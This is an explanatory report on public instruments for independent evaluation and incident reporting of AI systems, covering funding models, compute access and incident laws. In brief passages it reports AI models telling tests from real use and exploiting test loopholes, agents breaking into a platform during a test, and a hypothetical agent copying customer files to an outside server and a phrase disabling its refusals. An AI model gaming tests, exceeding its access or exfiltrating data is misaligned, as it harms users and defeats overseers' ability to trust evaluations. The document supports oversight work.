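# Public instruments for independent evaluation and incident reporting of AI systems

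## What are these instruments, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Governments have begun to set up ways to learn what advanced AI systems can do and how they fail, so that they do not have to rely only on the companies that make them. They pay independent evaluators, give outside researchers computing power, support standardised tests, require companies to report incidents and open channels for trusted outsiders to report flaws.

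All five instruments respond to an imbalance of information. A model's developer has the model, its test results and its usage logs. The public has almost none of this, yet bears part of the harm when the model fails or a criminal misuses it. Evaluators need the material that the developer keeps. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading AI companies therefore largely control who the evaluators are, what they test, who pays them, what the public sees and how others interpret the results.

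An AI vendor's contract can bar even paying customers from evaluating its product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for its new AI platform on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school nearly accepted, even though it had a standing AI committee and faculty who study AI governance. Last-minute negotiations removed the clause, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been boilerplate.

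### Why a developer may test too little

A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. A bad result can delay a release or put off customers, and the company decides how hard to look and how much to publish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example of selective testing in which Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversational style, to LM Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots. The model Meta released to the public differed substantially. Funding can raise similar doubts, as when OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath without the contributing mathematicians' knowledge. Outside testers also often measure substantially lower scores than developers report. The gap could come from bad faith or from the developer knowing better how to get good work out of its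 model, and someone who sees only the published score cannot tell which.

Even a scrupulous company will tend to test too little, because other people bear much of the harm that testing would prevent. Suppose, hypothetically, that a round of tests costs $5 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage. If the company would bear only $3 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, then skipping the tests saves it $2 million but leaves society as a whole $45 million worse off. Economists call the $47 million of damage borne by others an externality.

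Evidence about risk is also a public good, because once someone publishes it, everyone can use it, whether or not they helped fund it. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, can work on many other language models besides the one it was made for. A developer that looks for jailbreaks and publishes what it finds therefore does part of its rivals' testing for free, and it alone is embarrassed by the findings.

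The published record largely fits these incentives. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that developers' own reporting on environmental, privacy and labour effects scores close to zero, while outsiders often supply the most thorough work on bias and uneven performance. Those outsiders still depend on what developers disclose, since they cannot, for example, work out a model's energy use from its answers.

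### The case for relying on developers

Developers know their systems best. Their staff have watched the model through training and have tools that outsiders lack. An outside team with a few days and a public interface may miss an ability that an insider would draw out in an afternoon, and may then give false reassurance.

Outside testing also takes time and money, and the government pays part of the bill. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber-incident reports, though they think the benefits likely far exceed the cost. Each additional person with deep access to an unreleased model is another way it could leak, and a careless publication can give attackers a working method. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and in the United States a duty to disclose can conflict with the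 constitutional protection against compelled speech.

A broader complaint is that mandatory evaluation slows innovation. Ho and colleagues accept that procedure for its own sake is a real risk, but reply that evaluation can also speed up the spread of useful products by making vendors compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing. This is more a plausible forecast than a finding. Bommasani and colleagues argue more narrowly that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, and competitors already know some of it, so publishing it adds little burden. Sensitive details can go to a government agency or an approved auditor instead of the public.

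These objections are strongest against unlimited access and indiscriminate publication. Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run tests, but it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the results.

### "Trust but verify" and the evidence dilemma

Lawmakers face the same problem with less time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Testing before release helps less than it once did, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

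In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, and asked three experts to help the state find an effective approach. In the resulting California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues set out an approach they called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state relies on developers' expertise about their own technology but makes sure that others can independently check their claims. Rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harm after release produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules, so they need not settle every dispute about risk before they act.

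The case for the second half of the phrase rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a company can have good evidence for decades while the public argues from bad evidence. These cases are notorious, so they do not show how often that happens.

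California put much of the approach into law in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. The government checks are the weaker part so far. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, warns that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a critical first step, but they too think California must strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

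### The five instruments

Each instrument supplies something that "verify" needs.

1. Public money for independent evaluators: a government employs testers itself or pays outside organisations, so that their income does not come from the company whose model they examine.
2. Computing power for outside researchers: a public body gives researchers time on large computers, which they need to run and probe modern models at scale.
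3. Standardised tests: experts agree on and publish the tasks, conditions and scoring rules, so that different testers can compare their results.
4. Duties to report incidents: a law specifies which events a company must report, to which authority and by when.
5. Channels for flagging flaws: outside researchers and recognised expert bodies send what they find along a set route, ideally with protection from retaliation and a promise of timely handling.

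### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave in a controlled setting. Neither method shows what happens once people rely on a system. Ho and colleagues give the example of a medical model whose high score on diagnostic tasks does not show whether a hospital that adopts it misdiagnoses fewer patients. Finding that out requires comparing care with and without the model.

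Testing also differs by who does it. In first-party testing, a developer examines its own model, and in second-party testing, a contractor it hires does so. Third-party testers have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues say that third parties are independent, more numerous and more varied in background. Real arrangements blur these categories, since an evaluator may take no money from a company and still depend on its goodwill for access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen.

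How closely outsiders can examine a model depends on how its developer releases it. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, study them without asking permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it controls. Outsiders can query such a model cheaply, but the terms of service often forbid safety research, and the company can ban accounts that break those terms.

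An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little supervision. Agents have made incident reporting more urgent because they can do damage by themselves, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, though the exact definition varies by law. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not, such as when an agent tries to delete a customer's records and fails only because it lacks the password.

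### What the 10^26 threshold means

Legislators also have to decide which companies the duties cover. They usually base this on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, for its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

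A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the American threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and would pass the European threshold in under 12 days. The American threshold therefore covers organisations that can keep a very large computing centre occupied for months, and excludes nearly every university and start-up.

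Training compute is easy to measure and known before anyone uses the model, which explains much of its appeal. But it is a crude measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues observe that risk mostly varies by degree while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and they list alternatives such as test performance or the number of users. Bengio and colleagues add that a growing share of progress comes from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. A smaller, well-refined model can therefore outperform a larger, older one while its developer is still not covered by the law.

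### The main public bodies

- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's evaluator of advanced AI.
- CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026, is the US government's evaluation centre at the standards institute NIST, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
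- California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53.
- DIGIT is the New York State office with the corresponding role under that state's frontier AI law.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 11 jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up safety institutes or similar bodies.

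### One model, from training to use

A hypothetical company earns $2 billion a year and trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a large frontier developer under both California and New York law. During training, its staff run standardised tests on intermediate versions and see Heron become better at finding software flaws than the company's previous model. Other developers use the same tests, so Heron's scores can be compared with those of other companies' models.

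Before releasing Heron, the developer gives a government institute access to it. The institute's testers are publicly funded, so they don't lose income if they report problems. They find that Heron, working as an agent, can break into a simulated company network that it had failed to break into during the developer's own trials. The developer strengthens the safeguards and releases Heron as a closed model.

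University researchers now want to know how often the safeguards fail. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, they need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A public computing grant covers the computing time for these trials. The researchers find a phrase that switches off Heron's refusals and report it through a flagging channel. The same phrase may work on other companies' models, so the channel has to reach those companies as well as Heron's developer, preferably before the phrase becomes public.

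Some months later, a logistics firm is using Heron to run its warehouse software. The agent tries to copy customer files to an outside server, but a firewall stops it. The firm may report this near miss voluntarily, if it knows where to send the report and does not fear the consequences. At a second firm, which has no firewall, the agent succeeds in copying the files. If this event meets the legal definition of an incident, the developer must report it to the authorities. An official who has both reports can see a pattern that neither firm could see alone, and can ask the institute's testers to write a test for it before the next model arrives.

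## Who pays for independent evaluation, and does the source of money change the result?

Taxpayers funded the institute that tested Heron, but someone still set its budget and decided whether it could publish. Funding designs differ mainly in who makes these decisions. The table lists the usual terms, though individual contracts can change them.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who controls the findings | What happens when the money stops |
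|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government, which employs the testers | Ministers or the legislature, through the budget | The institute and the ministry above it | The institute shrinks or closes |
| Research grant | A public funder, from applications | The funder, up to a ceiling | Usually the researchers | The project ends, but its published tools remain |
| Public tender | A public authority, from rival bids | The winning bidder, within the authority's limit | Usually the authority | The testing ends, and the authority keeps the results |
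| Levy or pooled fund | The fund | The fund | Whoever the fund's rules name | Testing shrinks unless the fund has reserves |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor and the recipient | Usually the recipient | The recipient looks for another donor |
| Payment by the company tested | The company | The company and the evaluator | Often the company, through the contract | The evaluator loses a client and often its access to the model |

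A company can be required to pay for an evaluation without being allowed to choose the evaluator. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies gain the most from advanced models, so there is a case for making them pay for most of the testing. Letting them also do the testing is riskier, especially when governments base rules on the results.

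### Institutes paid from the public budget

DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, has allotted UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. The institute is a directorate of the ministry, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so ministers set its budget and its testers are civil servants. The Chancellor's 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says this is for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. If the government spread the £120 million evenly over the same four years, the institute would have £90 million a year.

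CAISI, the American counterpart, has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë*, an Albanian news report, attributes these figures to the Associated Press. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked for it to get more money.

NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also drawn on the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances federal technology projects. TMF's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists a $10 million investment in NIST's AI evaluation work that began in July 2024, of which NIST has committed about $6.2 million. NIST must repay part of the investment, which is awkward because testing produces public information and little revenue.

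A government institute can work with classified material, keep sensitive findings secure, and operate without relying on developers for business. Thurnherr and colleagues list these as its main advantages, and cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in which public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive. But an institute is expensive, and doing everything in-house gives outside evaluators no chance to develop. Testers without security clearance can also measure, for example, how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, so secrecy justifies less in-house work than one might expect.

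### Grants and tenders

UK AISI also funds outside researchers through its Challenge Fund, which has £5 million and awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum award. The funder chooses among applicants and then largely lets them run their projects independently. Researchers can therefore try methods that a cautious agency would not, but the funder has less control over quality.

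The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has a more commercial purpose. DSIT announced it in September 2025 as part of a plan to build a market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems work as claimed. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the money is for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new assurance methods, focusing on highly capable systems and the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

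Both programmes mainly pay for better testing methods, and neither guarantees that anyone will apply them to later models. A university team may spend its £200,000 building an excellent test and have no money left to run it when a developer releases a new model a year later.

Under a tender, a public authority describes the work it wants and evaluators bid for it. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The authority gets specialists without employing them, and can check their work as it proceeds. But it must know enough to write a good specification and recognise a bad bid. The contractor doesn't depend on the developer for its fee, but it wants the authority's next contract, so it may hesitate to report findings the authority would dislike.

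### Philanthropy and the New York centre

Donors can act faster than legislatures and fund work that no ministry wants, but they can also withdraw without having to explain why. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropic support for AI assessors as unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field.

New York has combined private and public money. In January 2026 the Office of Governor Hochul (2026) announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, with a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state. The centre will independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry. It will also help DIGIT, the state office that oversees frontier developers, review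 the safety frameworks those developers submit.

The centre has $55 million to start with, whereas UK AISI receives £60 million every year. Spread evenly over ten years, the $55 million would provide $5.5 million a year, about half of CAISSI's budget. The state's share is also a capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, while an evaluator's main continuing cost is skilled staff.

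The centre's largest named donor, Thomas Secunda, co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. Bloomberg does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so his gift avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But he also chairs Empire AI, the state's AI research project, to which the centre belongs, according to the Binghamton student newspaper Pipe Dream. Published rules on who appoints the director and who can delay a report would do more to establish the centre's independence than the announcement's description of it as independent.

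### When the tested company pays

A developer that hires its own evaluator can act quickly and easily give the evaluator access, but it can also hire someone else next time. Koivula and Tlaie note that many evaluation organisations are small, so losing one large client could threaten their survival. An evaluator's staff may also own shares in the developer, particularly if they used to work there, or may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the case of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

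Such conflicts do not prove that evaluators slant their reports. To find out whether they do, someone has to measure the same thing independently and compare the results. That is hard to do with AI evaluations, but researchers have done it with factory pollution.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution.

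The system's formal safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could also lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial. At the average price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

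The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" used the same methods at the same spots, typically about ten days after the audit.
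4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of readings as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

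Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the fall. Some false reporting continued, and auditors at these plants still reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

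The plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, while air pollution barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

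The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cleanup came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate audits therefore put mainly the dirtiest plants at risk of these penalties, which explains why those plants did most of the cleanup. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

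The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped too. When it began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

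### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for its own rating, much as a Gujarat factory paid for its own audit. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged issuers and the other charged investors, who want to know about bad risks before they buy. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

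Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the expertise to do better, which suggests that training and certifying evaluators would not be enough to solve the problem.

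These findings are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because no one assigned issuers to agencies at random, and agencies that charge investors may differ from their rivals in other ways. But the pattern is similar in a richer country with a more sophisticated market, which makes it harder to attribute the Gujarat result to weak local institutions.

American reforms left issuers choosing and paying their rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, and later federal law restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

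### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat case that applies most directly to AI evaluation. An evaluator who loses a developer's goodwill may also lose access to the model, which gives the developer leverage that a Gujarat factory lacked.

Back-checks could work even better for AI in one respect. A second team can repeat a test on exactly the stored version of a model that the first team examined, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Even occasional repeats would make dishonesty risky. If a fund repeated a random one in five evaluations, an evaluator who distorted three reports would have a 49 per cent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). Repeating a test requires the developer to keep the tested version and let the second team use it.

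Results would be harder to interpret for AI models than for pollution in Gujarat, where the limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre and any competent laboratory could measure them. No such limit has been agreed for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. A second team may also find an ability that an honest first team missed for lack of skill or time. A bonus for matching the second team's results could then penalise the first team, and a bonus for finding dangers would encourage exaggeration.

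Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and an evaluator must spend time learning how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of preparation. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period so they do not grow too close to one company. A fund could do both by keeping an evaluator with a developer for several model releases and then assigning a new one.

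Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. No AI regulator has a comparable record of acting on bad test results, so better-funded evaluators might produce more honest reports about AI models without making developers change much.

### Pooled funds and levies

The closest AI proposal to Gujarat's central pool comes from Koivula and Tlaie. They suggest that leading developers each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund.

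The plan breaks the commercial tie between a company and its evaluator, but contributions would be voluntary, at least at first, so a company that dislikes a report could stop paying. A levy set by law removes that option, and it can be based on revenue instead of capital spending.

Under a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a developer at the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws would pay $0.5 million a year, and a developer earning $50 billion would pay $50 million. At about $1.33 to the pound, the smaller payment would cover roughly two of UK AISI's largest Challenge Fund grants. The larger would be five times CAISI's annual budget but less than two-thirds of UK AISI's £60 million.

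The cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to its developer's revenue. If a thorough round of tests costs $5 million, as in the earlier hypothetical, the smaller developer's levy would pay for a tenth of a round and the larger developer's for ten rounds. So the fund has to spend money from large developers on testing small developers' models, which is defensible because a dangerous model from a small company can do just as much harm.

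A levy on revenue collects nothing from a company that trains a very powerful model before it has anything to sell. A levy on capital spending would collect money from that company, but it would need a clear rule for separating AI spending from spending on ordinary data centres, and companies would have an incentive to label as much as possible as ordinary data centre spending.

### Political control and dependence on industry

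One objection to public funding is that politicians will interfere with the findings, and recent events at CAISSI make this hard to dismiss. In April 2026 the centre's new director left within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

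None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent ministry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But when an evaluator cannot publish, for whatever reason, the public has little to verify.

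Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would not guarantee the money, because Congress authorises spending and provides it in separate steps. To protect the findings, a law would also need to set out when the centre must publish and who may withhold a report. Having several funders offers some protection too, since a ministry can silence its own institute more easily than a university with a private endowment.

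Levies raise the opposite worry, that evaluators will come to depend on the industry they test. A compulsory levy with independent assignment prevents any one company from rewarding or punishing its evaluator, but the fund still has a small stake in the industry's income. If a critical report delayed a product and cost the $50 billion developer $2 billion in sales, the fund would lose $2 million.

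A bigger problem is that most of the money could come from one company. If one developer earned $50 billion and four others earned $500 million each, just meeting the threshold, the levy would raise $52 million, 96 per cent of it from the largest developer. That company would have a strong claim to a say in how the fund is run, and would lobby hard over the rate. A reserve of one or two years' spending would protect the fund against sudden losses, and barring contributors from choosing evaluators or approving reports would limit the company's influence.

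Public bodies can come to depend on the industry even without a levy. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The lab's task is to detect biological threats, not to judge those companies' products, so the donated credits create no direct conflict of interest. An evaluator that relied on such credits would have a conflict, because the companies it tests could decline to renew them.

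## How do researchers outside the companies get computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity lab credits that will let its researchers query the companies' models. Many safety experiments also need computing power that the researchers control themselves. These experiments run mostly on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models perform. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and public schemes usually allocate time on them in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

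### What the experiments need

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of memory. A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB. A common type of accelerator has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5), and it also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so in practice a team would want two servers (16 accelerators).

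Few academics have that many GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Even four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each would hold less than a third of the model.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, lets researchers test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. It needs much more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store information about how to adjust each parameter. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so fine-tuning the whole trillion-parameter model would take 16,000 GB, or 200 accelerators. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small number of added parameters.

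Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings by recording its intermediate calculations and sometimes altering them to see how its answers change. They need access to the model's weights to do this.

Agent tests take a lot of time because one attempt can last for hours and a rare failure shows up only after many attempts. If each attempt takes an hour and the 16 accelerators can handle 20 at once, the 30,000 trials from the Heron example would take 1,500 hours, or 24,000 GPU hours.

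Plenty of useful research needs relatively little computing power. *ThinkSafe* (2026) presents a safety training method for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers ran all their experiments on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. But published figures often understate what a project used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey answers. About 46 per cent of these authors had used more GPUs than their papers indicated, and 15 per cent had used fewer. Experiments left out of the papers could explain the extra GPUs.

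### Hardware, cloud credits and model credits

A team with its own hardware or time on a public supercomputer can load any open-weight model, alter it and record what happens inside it. But hardware is expensive to buy and maintain, and researchers who share a fixed number of chips have to queue.

Cloud credits pay for time on a commercial provider's machines. They allow much the same experiments, and a team can rent 200 accelerators for a week without having to find a use for them afterwards. Once the credits run out, the team has to pay for further use, and *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) describes commercial cloud computing for AI as often prohibitively expensive for research.

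Credits for a company's model are more restrictive. The researcher sends prompts and receives answers through the company's programming interface, or API, but normally cannot see the weights or the intermediate calculations. The company can log the prompts, and it can update or withdraw the model during a study. Even so, most outsiders who test closed models at scale do it this way. Two American funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, have started to arrange API access through research grants.

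Some projects need both supercomputer time and API credits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a safety study by the philanthropically funded group Geodesic Research, used both. UK AISI provided time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. OpenAI and Anthropic gave API credits, which the researchers used to generate training data and grade answers. The researchers write that they could not have done the work without the supercomputer time.

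### The public schemes in late 2026

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers, educators and students with federal supercomputers, datasets, models and company cloud credits. It has no single supercomputer of its own. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in 2024, and it has since supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. These include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026), so someone evaluating OpenAI's models may rely on a scheme that OpenAI helps supply. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public cluster in California, puts the federal capacity at about 5,000 H100 GPUs and considers it too small for national needs.

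In September 2026 NSF began to turn the pilot into a permanent service by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which announced the award, will run the centre. The award provides $7 million a year for coordination, a national portal and user support, but the partners still have to provide the chips. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a grant-software company's blog, describes a monthly cycle for allocating resources. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. This will pay for coordination, staff development and training, while the hubs pool money from states, universities, donors and companies to build the computing facilities. Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that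 senators have reintroduced a bill to do so after earlier attempts failed.

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns its machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips at Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel GPUs at Dawn, in Cambridge. A third machine, Zenith, opened in Cambridge in June 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) says the £36 million investment would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold. The first phase of AIRR cost £300 million, and the government has promised another £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030.

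In the European Union, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers together with member states. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI Factories, or support centres built around AI supercomputers, and 13 linked sites called Antennas. Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe’s artificial intelligence development network* (2025) puts the total commitment at €2.6 billion. The most powerful EuroHPC machine, JUPITER, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, but EuroHPC JU allocates only 35 to 50 per cent of the time on its supercomputers. Much larger "AI Gigafactories" are planned, with up to €10 billion of public money. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission expects to choose the winning bids by early 2027, so these sites will not help researchers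 soon.

California has not yet built CalCompute. SB 53 provides for a public cloud cluster, preferably within the University of California, and for a 14-member consortium to design it and send the legislature a framework by 1 January 2027. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition said that lawmakers had not done so and that the consortium could not form until they did.

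New York is further along with Empire AI, the consortium that includes the new Binghamton centre. The coalition puts Empire AI's cost at $400 million and calls it the closest American counterpart to CalCompute. Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, so an evaluator from elsewhere would probably need a partner at one of them.

The British and European schemes publish the most detail about how they allocate computing time. The fourth column of the table converts each maximum allocation into the number of chips that would use it up if they ran continuously.

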